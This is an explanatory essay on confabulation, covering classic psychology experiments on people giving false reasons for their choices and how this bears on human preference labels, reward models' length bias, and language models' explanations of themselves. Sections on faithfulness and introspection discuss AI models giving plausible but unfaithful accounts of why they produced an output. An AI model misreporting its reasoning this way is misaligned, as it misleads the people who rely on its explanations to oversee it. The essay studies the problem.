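# Confabulated reasons in human feedback and in AI models' explanations of themselves

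## What a stated reason claims, and where AI training uses one

In the study of everyday choices, confabulation means sincerely explaining a choice with a reason that did not produce it. Psychologists have looked for it in healthy people since at least the 1970s. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build language models pay people to compare the models' answers, sometimes have those people write down why they preferred one, and also ask the models to explain their own outputs.

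For example, a rater might read two answers to a medical question, pick response A over response B, and write "it is more accurate". Response A is also twice as long. Suppose the rater would have picked B if A had been cut to B's length without losing any facts. Then length decided the choice, and the written reason is wrong about why the rater picked A, though A may well be more accurate.

Length plausibly influences which answer people prefer, within limits. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in pairwise comparisons of clinical answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, often with no gain in safety-critical quality. The effect appears smaller in general chat. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model applying the principle "prefer the longer response" reproduced about 57% of the human labels in two public datasets,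 compared with 50% by chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest. People also often want the detail that makes an answer long, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, so nobody can tell from a single label whether length itself drove the choice.

### Cause, justification, and claim about the response

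A rater who says "It is more accurate" may be reporting what caused the choice, or may be justifying it with a consideration that would make A the right pick whether or not it influenced the rater. The rater is also making a claim about response A, which anyone can check against a textbook without knowing about the rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and reasons that explain an action but are neither normative nor motivating. In the example, length might be a reason of this third kind.

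In *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, Bortolotti (2017) describes three imaginary shoppers. Each takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says they chose it because it was the brightest.

- Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that. Her account of her choice is accurate; her belief about the stockings is false.
- Roberto picked the pair because of where it lay, then cited brightness. He confabulates, and acquires a false belief about the stockings along the way.
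- Swati also picked by position, but she hears the question as a request for a good reason to take that pair. She offers one, and it does not fit four identical pairs.

A rater could be in any of these positions. Perhaps A's length made it look better researched, and the rater then chose it because it seemed accurate, as with Sylvia. Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that psychologists routinely mistake such cases for confabulation. His example is a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect the grades. A reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian in one mood and imaginative in another. Sandis holds that the mood explains why Moody saw the essay as he did, but that the merits and faults he perceived are still his reasons for the grade.

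Sandis is right that showing length changes a choice does not by itself show that the stated reason was false. That is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the grades, since Moody's student would have got a different mark on a different day. Whether the stated reason was false does matter for the remedy. A fact-check should change the mind of a rater who wrongly judged an answer accurate because it was long, but it should do little for a rater who chose the longer answer and came up with "accurate" as the reason afterwards.

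### What confabulation is not

Bortolotti defines confabulation by the poor grounds for an explanation, so by her definition a confabulated explanation could happen to be true. Experimenters can detect a false reason far more easily than a true one held on poor grounds. This favours the narrower definition given at the start, in which a reason is confabulated if it did not produce the choice but the person sincerely thinks it did.

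Confabulation differs from lying in that the confabulator believes the reason they give. A rater is lying if he knows that he skimmed both answers and took the longer one, but writes "more accurate" to satisfy whoever is paying. Confabulation also differs from forgetting, because someone who has forgotten why they chose can say so, whereas a confabulator supplies a reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the paper that set off the modern debate, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noted that people admit ignorance more readily in some cases than in others. People asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, but when asked why they like a particular person, they answer fluently.

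In medicine, confabulation is a disorder of memory. StatPearls, a clinical reference work, describes patients who produce false memories without intending to deceive, most commonly in Korsakoff syndrome, which also leaves them unable to form new memories. Bortolotti gives the example of Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry says he has been married for four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he already has four children, he says they are adopted, though they are his biological children. The rater has no such impairment and remembers which response he picked, but he is wrong about why he picked it.

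Rationalisation is closely related to confabulation. The philosopher Jefferson treats self-explanation as the core of confabulation and self-justification as the core of rationalisation, and notes that one remark can involve both. For language models, "confabulation" means only that the reason in the model's text did not produce the output it is supposed to explain, and implies nothing about sincerity.

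### From preference labels to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model using preference labels, which record which of two responses a rater judged better. Some interfaces also record how much better; raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on the method that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

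From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the rater picks A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap with a push almost three times as strong, because the prediction was further off. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

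The formula has no term for a rater's reason. If a reward model's only input were which response was longer, and raters had preferred the longer one 57% of the time, the best fit would be a score gap of about 0.28, since sigmoid(0.28) is 0.57. Longer responses would get that bonus even if every rater had written "accurate" under every label. Raters' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a small, consistent bias does not. Developers then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs, and Lambert warns that heavy optimisation amplifies this sort of bias.

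Real reward models take the whole text as input, and their treatment of length varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics questions, where padding can lengthen an answer without making it less correct. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, gave wordier answers higher scores, while some state-of-the-art ones had overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

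### Where the words come in

The standard recipe discards stated reasons, but developers also collect and use them in at least four forms, so confabulated reasons could still do harm. These forms rely on different parts of what a reason claims.

A rationale is a rater's written reason for a preference label. Anyone who tallies rationales to learn what raters value assumes that the stated reasons caused the labels, so a confabulated rationale would mislead them. Someone who uses a rationale to look for factual errors in a response only needs its claim about the response to be true.

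A critique states what is right or wrong in a response, and may or may not explain the rater's label. "The dose in the second paragraph is ten times too high" is useful even if the rater chose between the responses by length. Lambert lists written critiques among the alternatives to pairwise labels, as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers don't often use extensively.

An LLM judge is a language model that replaces the human rater, and developers can have it explain its verdicts. Longer answers also tend to get better verdicts from LLM judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to three places better on multi-turn conversations. The study compared rankings by the same judge on the same question and adjusted for which model wrote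 each answer. It did not change the length of individual answers, so some of the longer ones may have deserved their rank.

Finally, a self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an output. Text that a model writes before its answer may help produce that answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, and can at best describe how it was produced.

### Faithful, plausible, grounded, privileged

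Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They point out that a system trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible text that is not guaranteed to be faithful. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

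Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because researchers cannot simply observe a model's decision process and must rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions vary across tasks and models. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know which test produced it.

A self-report can be accurate by luck. Suppose a rater gives "more accurate" as her reason for every label. She is right whenever accuracy decided her choice, but she would have written the same thing if length had decided it. Her reports lack grounding, which a self-report has when the process it describes causes it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) states this as a counterfactual: if the internal property changes, the report should change with it.

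Privileged access also requires knowledge of one's own processes that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or physiological measurements.

Researchers dispute whether self-reports need privileged access to count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only an accurate report with a causal link to the internal state. Their example is a model that writes a sentence, reads it back, and correctly judges whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), give a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping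 person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person now reports their fever correctly, and the fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same number. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same computation or less. Their standard is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's self-report over an outside evaluator's judgment.

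### The observer comparison

Privileged access is an advantage over outsiders, so testing for it requires comparing self-reports with outsiders' accounts. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a verbal report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers say when given a general description of the situation.

They illustrated the rule with an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated her on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw a file guessed the same influences from one-line summaries. For ratings of intelligence, both groups were very accurate. Participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects,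 and observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, participants' reports were poor, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better. Across all four ratings, the two groups' answers correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99.

If an outsider with the same evidence explains a choice as well as the chooser does, the chooser's report gives no sign of privileged access, because common beliefs about what influences people would be enough to produce it. The chooser may still have that access, though. A participant might look inward, an observer might reason from common sense, and both might conclude that good grades made the applicant seem clever. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued for this reason that using observer similarity as evidence leaves the test confounded. The ratings where both groups made the same mistake are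 harder to explain this way, since participants who could observe their own reasoning should have avoided it. Even so, each correlation is based on only five pairs of group averages, one for each factor, which is weak evidence for a broad conclusion.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, showed observers every choice that a matched participant had made and paid them for accuracy. The choosers described their own decision processes better than the observers did. This suggests introspection but does not quite establish it, because choosers also know things about themselves that they did not learn by looking inward. Someone from Manhattan, for example, may know that people like them give up space for a better location. Morris and colleagues also found that observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better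 than other observers.

With language models, the outsider can be another model or a much simpler classifier. Song and colleagues had four models judge sampling temperature from a prompt and the sentence generated from it. The models did no better on their own sentences than on each other's. But accuracy was around chance throughout, so none of them could do the task, and the tie doesn't show that an outsider can match a competent self-report. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained small classifiers that saw only the input text. These matched models at predicting labels that earlier researchers had derived from the models' internal states.

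To compare how accurately a chooser and an observer explain a choice, researchers need an independent measure of what drove it, which they can get in several ways. They hide or change a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson's passers-by, for example, favoured the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings but never named position as a reason. They swap the chosen option for a rejected one, which people often then defend. Johansson et al. (2006) study this effect, called choice blindness, in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*. They compare the weights people say they gave to each attribute with the weights their choices imply. They check whether a self-description predicts later behaviour. In a language model, they can also alter the computation behind an answer and see whether the model's report changes with it.

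## Experiments that change a cause people do not mention

An experimenter can find out what influenced a choice, without relying on the chooser's explanation, by introducing the cause. The experimenter randomly divides people into groups, changes one thing for one group, and compares the groups' behaviour. If it differs by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. The experimenter then asks people why they acted as they did, often with an open question first and then one that names the factor. People can answer wrongly by omitting a factor that influenced them or by citing one that had no effect.

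Nisbett and Wilson based their case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* on older experiments of this kind and a series of their own small studies. They chose everyday tasks and took care that participants knew about both the factor and their own response. They admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, but they were bad at finding them. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to be irrelevant had one, and they judged their own predictions no more accurate than the participants' reports.

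### Causes that people left out

The stocking study is the best known of the series. The researchers discovered the effect of position by accident when they tried, and failed, to manipulate the smell of garments on display. In a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them, usually with a worried glance. A larger study, in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns, also found a preference for items on the right.

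In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

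Some of the students' explanations were probably right. If 20% of the students gave the target word and 10% would have given it anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation for them. The experiment cannot show which students those were. When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them, but these reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others the students who reported one outnumbered those probably influenced by as much as 2.4 to 1.

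In a stranger case, students seemed to reverse cause and effect when judging a teacher with an accent. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor. In one version he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion, and in the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, he averaged 5.48 when warm and 3.18 when cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and the great majority of the second.

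The researchers then asked 34 of the students whether their liking for him had affected those ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less.

The first answer is more clearly wrong. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so he had not simply smiled more when playing the warm part. His manner therefore changed how people saw him, though they denied it. The students who watched without sound could not judge whether he had softened his accent. The researchers also never varied his looks or accent separately, so they could not show that these features had no effect on liking. They concede that the students who saw the cold version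 may have been partly right, but point out that the students who saw the warm version would then have been wrong to think the same features had made no difference.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar omissions in older work. The psychologists Latané and Darley had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. However they put the question, participants kept saying that the other people had not influenced them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, some people took a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could blame those symptoms only on the shocks. A typical explanation was that the participant had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed any of their symptoms to the pill. These interviews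 were unpublished, and the idea that participants blamed the pill for their symptoms was the experimenters' own theory. Nisbett and Wilson argue that, whatever the process was, something about the pill and its description changed what people did, and hardly anyone mentioned it.

### Causes that people added

In three of the studies, the factor had no measurable effect, but people said it had one. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the messy crib. Cutting it changed the scene's average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not lower their ratings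 of the film, but 55% said it had. Showing the picture out of focus also had no effect, though only 27% said it had lowered their rating. In the third study, a promise that electric shocks would do "no permanent damage" made no difference to how much shock people predicted they would take, but most said it had.

These are the weakest of the studies. A passage can affect readers differently even when its average effect is zero. The experimenter had also just apologised for the poor viewing conditions when he asked about the noise, so participants may have said yes out of politeness.

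People made both errors in a classic experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most never found the hardest solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, people said that it had just dawned on them, or that they realised the cord would swing with a weight on it. One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging through trees.

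With persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the hint. A second manipulation casts doubt even on their reports. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord was useless as a hint. When he gave some people this hint before the real one, they all credited it and denied that the real one had helped. A weight on a cord looks much more like the solution than the real hint, a moving cord, does. However, the task was spatial, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may find spatial thinking unusually hard to put into words.

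Patients with a "split brain" are an extreme case. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter can then show a picture to only one half. In most people the left half controls speech. In the best-known example, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a patient's left half a chicken claw and his right half a snowy scene. The patient then chose from a set of other pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, argues that the left half cannot know, even in principle, where such a choice came from, so we should expect a fluent wrong answer if people generally make up their explanations.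 The patient's answer shows that someone can readily give a reason with no access to the cause. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains do the same, since surgery has not cut off their access.

### Shared theories in place of observation

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a response judge which types of factor could plausibly have caused it, rather than consulting a memory of the process. People base these judgments on theories they already hold. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop when the light changes. Others are absorbed from the culture without being stated, or come from personal experience. When no theory fits, people may look for a cause that resembles the effect. For example, the knit or weave of a pair of stockings seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table.

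Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies had not been there, though to him this would feel like introspection.

If this account is right, people who were never in the experiment should give the same answers as participants, because they hold the same theories. In several studies, they did. People who only heard Latané and Darley's experiments described also said that bystanders would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work resembled the participants' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the cues' actual effects. Students who read the Updike scene without the crib passage predicted that the passage would have almost the same effect that other students reported.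 In Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant, participants and observers also agreed closely, including on the ratings where both were wrong.

The account also predicts that people will report a cause accurately when it is easy to notice, sounds like a cause, and has few tempting alternatives. If a stranger hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. Reports should be poor for what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the order in which someone sees the options, or how an option contrasts with the one before it. The account also predicts that people will overlook things that did not happen, like a greeting that never came, and tone of voice, which they have few words for. Reports should get more stereotyped over time as people forget the details.

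Nisbett and Wilson expect trained car mechanics to describe fairly well how they weigh the signs of ignition trouble, because somebody taught them the rules and they get feedback on how they apply them. On this view, a mechanic's accurate report shows that he remembers the rules but is no evidence that he observed himself applying them.

### The objections

Nisbett and Wilson raised some of the best objections themselves. A factor that doubles the odds of a choice may still be a small part of why someone made it, so participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. That would justify the answer of students who said their mother used Tide, but it would not justify flatly denying that the other factor had any effect. People may also have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson give the stocking study as an example, since it is awkward to tell an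 interviewer that you judged quality by where the stockings lay. The 1981 paper *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their own data do not hold up once one allows for the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants to hear.

In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm objects to inferring that people don't understand their own behaviour because they fail to name the manipulated variable. In many of these experiments, each person sees only one version. A student who watched the cold teacher never saw the warm one, so could not compare the two. Having no comparison makes the student's mistake more forgivable but hardly makes the report more reliable. Most people who explain a choice outside a laboratory have also seen only one version of events.

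Smith and Miller made the most direct early attack in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that their own reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data gave clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. The choice of analysis matters because a group's average can look wrong even if the individuals whom a factor affected most also report the most influence. Anyone citing the job-applicant study as proof that introspection adds nothing should mention this dispute over its data.

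Smith and Miller also complained that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers partly answers this, because participants could have done better than the observers. But they weakened this test in the same paper by conceding that people know their own history, sensations, intentions and focus of attention, and that this knowledge will sometimes let them outdo an observer. Someone who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back will explain his irritation better than a bystander can. Nisbett and Wilson call this access to "content" rather than "process". Without a sharp line between the two, they could explain away almost any case in which a participant outdid an observer, and Smith and Miller say that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes in question. Smith and Miller advised studying when people have access to their mental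 processes instead of asking whether they do.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks raise an objection to the stocking case that they credit to Smith and Miller. Newell and Shanks distinguish a proximal cause, the thought that triggers a decision, from a distal cause, which led to that thought. Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose each shopper preferred the current pair whenever it was no worse than the last one. Since the four pairs were identical, the shopper would end up choosing the rightmost. On this view, position affected only the order of the comparisons, and the comparisons were about quality, so the shoppers were correct to cite quality and to deny that position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing flats from Monday to Thursday and taking the last one, which nobody would call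 an unconscious influence of the day of the week.

This is a good explanation of the position effect, and Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something like it, a shopper's habit of holding off on the first garments seen. It is less convincing as a defence of what the shoppers said. Under the proposed rule, a shopper finds no difference in quality each time she compares two pairs, so she favours the newer one. An accurate shopper would have said that the pairs seemed equally good and that she took the last one. Newell and Shanks allow that the rule might leave her wrongly believing the last pair to be better. If she formed that belief before choosing, she was wrong only about the stockings, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, but if she formed it afterwards, she confabulated. Newell and Shanks are right that the interviewers needed to ask about such a rule. Because they did not, the most famous example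 in the field does not show whether the belief came before or after the choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reanalysis of the stocking case in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have tested people on the psychological causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about one's behaviour or looking back on it. This defence may well succeed for introspection as philosophers understand it, but it does little to support the reliability of written reasons, because a reason written after a choice is a claim about causes that the writer reaches by looking back.

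### What survives of the 1977 case

The sweeping claim that people have no more insight into their own responses than observers do has not held up. Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers did, and the choosers whom Morris and colleagues tested in 2025 also did better than observers. Nisbett and Wilson never claimed that people could not be accurate. They noted that interrupting someone in the middle of a decision, or coaching them to pay attention to it, might give better results than asking seconds or minutes later. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) developed this idea with a model of how people who think aloud put into words what they are holding in short-term memory. Such reports are more likely to be accurate than reasons reconstructed afterwards, at least for information the person was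 attending to.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2014) replied that this conclusion rested on a biased sample of the literature. The practical problem remains whichever side is right. Even if position worked entirely through conscious comparisons of quality, rearranging identical stockings would change which pair people called the best, and their explanations would not reveal that position had affected their choice.

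The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that people asked shortly after a choice often fail to mention a factor that shifted choices across the group, especially when it does not sound like a reason. Their denial that the factor influenced them is weak evidence that it did not. A company that wants to know whether the order of two responses affects its raters can find out by swapping the order and comparing the labels, whereas asking the raters would mostly reveal whether they think order ought to matter. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models by planting a hint in a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

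The design's main limit is that it identifies causes only for groups, so it cannot distinguish a shopper whose stated reason was false from one who would have chosen the same pair in any position. Although the 1977 paper received much attention, Johansson et al. could find no experimental programme continuing its work in 2006. They proposed choice blindness as a way to resume that work, using a design that manipulates each person's choice individually.

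## Experiments that swap a person's choice

An experimenter can use a card trick to get people to explain a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tried this on 120 people at Lund University in Sweden. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. On a swapped trial, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering the photograph itself with his sleeve. About two seconds after the faces disappeared from view, the participant picked up the card, looked at the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

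Each participant judged 15 pairs of faces and gave reasons for six of the choices. The experimenter swapped three of those six, always at the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers also varied how alike the two faces were.

After excluding two participants who saw through badly performed tricks, the researchers had 354 swaps. Participants gave some sign of noticing at the time in 46 of them, or 13%. Even when participants had unlimited time and the faces were dissimilar, they gave such a sign in no more than 27% of swaps.

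Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they thought of the experiment, whether they had found anything odd, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. They then described an imaginary experiment with secretly switched faces to anyone who had not mentioned a swap, and asked whether they would notice. Of those who had noticed none of the swaps, 84% thought they would notice. Finally, the researchers revealed the trick, asked again whether participants had noticed it, and let anyone who said yes pick out the swapped pictures. Counting every form of detection raised the total to at most 26% of swaps.

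The researchers named the effect choice blindness. However, they measured only whether people reported a swap, and someone who said nothing may still have noticed it. This possibility later became the main point of dispute over the method.

### The reasons people gave

Raters who did not know which trials were swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations from swapped and ordinary trials. People explaining a swapped choice were also no more likely to laugh or to say that they had no idea why they made it. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of explanations.

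Many explanations would fit either face. Someone who says "she has a nice face" while holding the card they rejected might be recalling what they liked about the face they chose. The strongest evidence of confabulation therefore comes from explanations that cite a feature only the rejected face had. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, someone who chose a blonde woman says they picked her for her dark hair. Dark hair cannot have drawn them to a blonde woman, so that individual's explanation is false, whereas the experiments of the 1970s could only show that a group had overlooked a cause.

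The researchers counted such a case only when all three raters agreed. They also found explanations that fit only the original face. For example, one participant praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. These participants still had some memory of their original choice after the swap.

Johansson et al. repeated the comparison in 2006 with 80 new participants and used a computer to count the words in their explanations. They analysed 163 explanations from undetected swaps and 228 from ordinary trials. The experimenter encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, in case signs of invention built up over time. The researchers measured pauses, laughter, vocabulary, tense, hedges such as "perhaps", and the pronouns that liars tend to use less.

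Only two of more than 30 measures differed between explanations of real and swapped choices. In the long explanations, people describing a face they had really chosen used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The method could detect some differences, since it found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations. Software using similar features can tell written lies from truths about 60–65% of the time, but Johansson et al. doubted that anyone could build such a model for their recordings.

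If people's reasons for swapped choices sound just like their reasons for ordinary ones, they may be making up both, a possibility the 2005 paper raised. Similar wording is weak support for this, because there are few things to say about a photograph of a face, and a person who really chose a woman for her eyes may sound just like a person inventing that reason. The comparison does show that, at least for quick judgments of faces, a confident and detailed explanation is no more likely than a vague one to be about the real choice.

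### How often people report a swap

In a commentary published with Johansson et al.'s paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London objected that people probably don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested testing moral decisions. The Lund researchers did so later, after an experiment on shopping.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a supermarket stall where 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas. Each trick jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over and serve the other variety. Shoppers then sampled their supposed favourite again and explained why they liked it better, including some who had chosen cinnamon-apple jam and were now eating grapefruit.

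In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general moral principles, and others rated moral issues then in the Swedish news. When they turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked for an explanation.

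In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues tested 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 and 117 children aged 7 to 10. The adolescents chose between pictures of classroom chairs on a computer and wrote down their reasons. The younger children chose between plastic toys, face to face with an experimenter.

| Choice | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported later |
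|---|---|---|
| Faces (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | about 13% more |
| Jam (Hall and colleagues) | 14.4% | 6.2% more |
| Tea (Hall and colleagues) | 13.8% | 6.9% more |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 33.8% | 10.6% more |
| Moral issues in the news (Hall and colleagues) | 48.6% | 1.4% more |
| Classroom chairs, ages 11–16 (Sauerland and colleagues) | about 10% | about 56%, counted separately |
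| Toys, ages 7–10 (Sauerland and colleagues) | 51–63% | 53–73%, counted separately |

Sauerland and colleagues counted everyone who identified the swap afterwards, so their figures for later detection can include pupils who had already reported it. In roughly another 12% of the jam and tea swaps, shoppers said that the second sample was different in some way, such as stronger or sweeter, but didn't realise that it was the other product.

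Only about one in ten of the adolescents wrote anything about the swap, but more than half could identify it later. They had a hint, because the questionnaire told them that the researchers had manipulated some students' choices. The adolescents chose on a screen and wrote down their reasons, so their task is the closest of these to the work of people who compare AI responses. Researchers have since tried the same swap on people who do that work.

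The similarity of the options has an inconsistent effect on how often people notice a swap. It made no difference for the adolescents or for the adults who compared faces in 2005, but shoppers noticed more swaps between the least similar jams and teas than between the most similar ones.

People who agreed or disagreed more strongly with a moral statement were more likely to correct a reversal. But they still missed 31.4% of reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

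Raising the stakes has done little to help people notice the swap. Adolescents who believed that their headmaster would act on their choices noticed no more often than the others. Hall and colleagues promised half of the shoppers a free jar or packet of whatever they chose. This made no difference to detection for jam and lowered it for tea from 46.3% to 19.6%. The researchers considered whether a gift makes people less willing to complain, but thought it more likely that some shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice when they hadn't.

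Helping people remember their choice may make them more likely to notice a swap. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first helped participants recall how they had chosen. The paper also describes a 2018 study in which eyewitnesses were warned that errors might occur in the identification procedure. Detection did not differ significantly between witnesses warned before the swap and those warned after it, though those warned beforehand may have reacted faster.

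Marchant and colleagues tested whether people report more swaps when they trust the experimenter less. Their participants compared faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". They could report a swap by clicking "I chose the other card". In an experiment with 77 students, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after the first swap. An actor posing as a researcher dealt with it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. Of the students who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

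In another experiment, 41 students chatted in the waiting room with an actor who either praised or criticized the laboratory. Nobody who heard the praise reported the first swap, while 25% of those who heard the criticism did. This difference had also disappeared by the last swap. A welcome message hinting that the researchers were inexperienced had a similarly brief effect on online participants.

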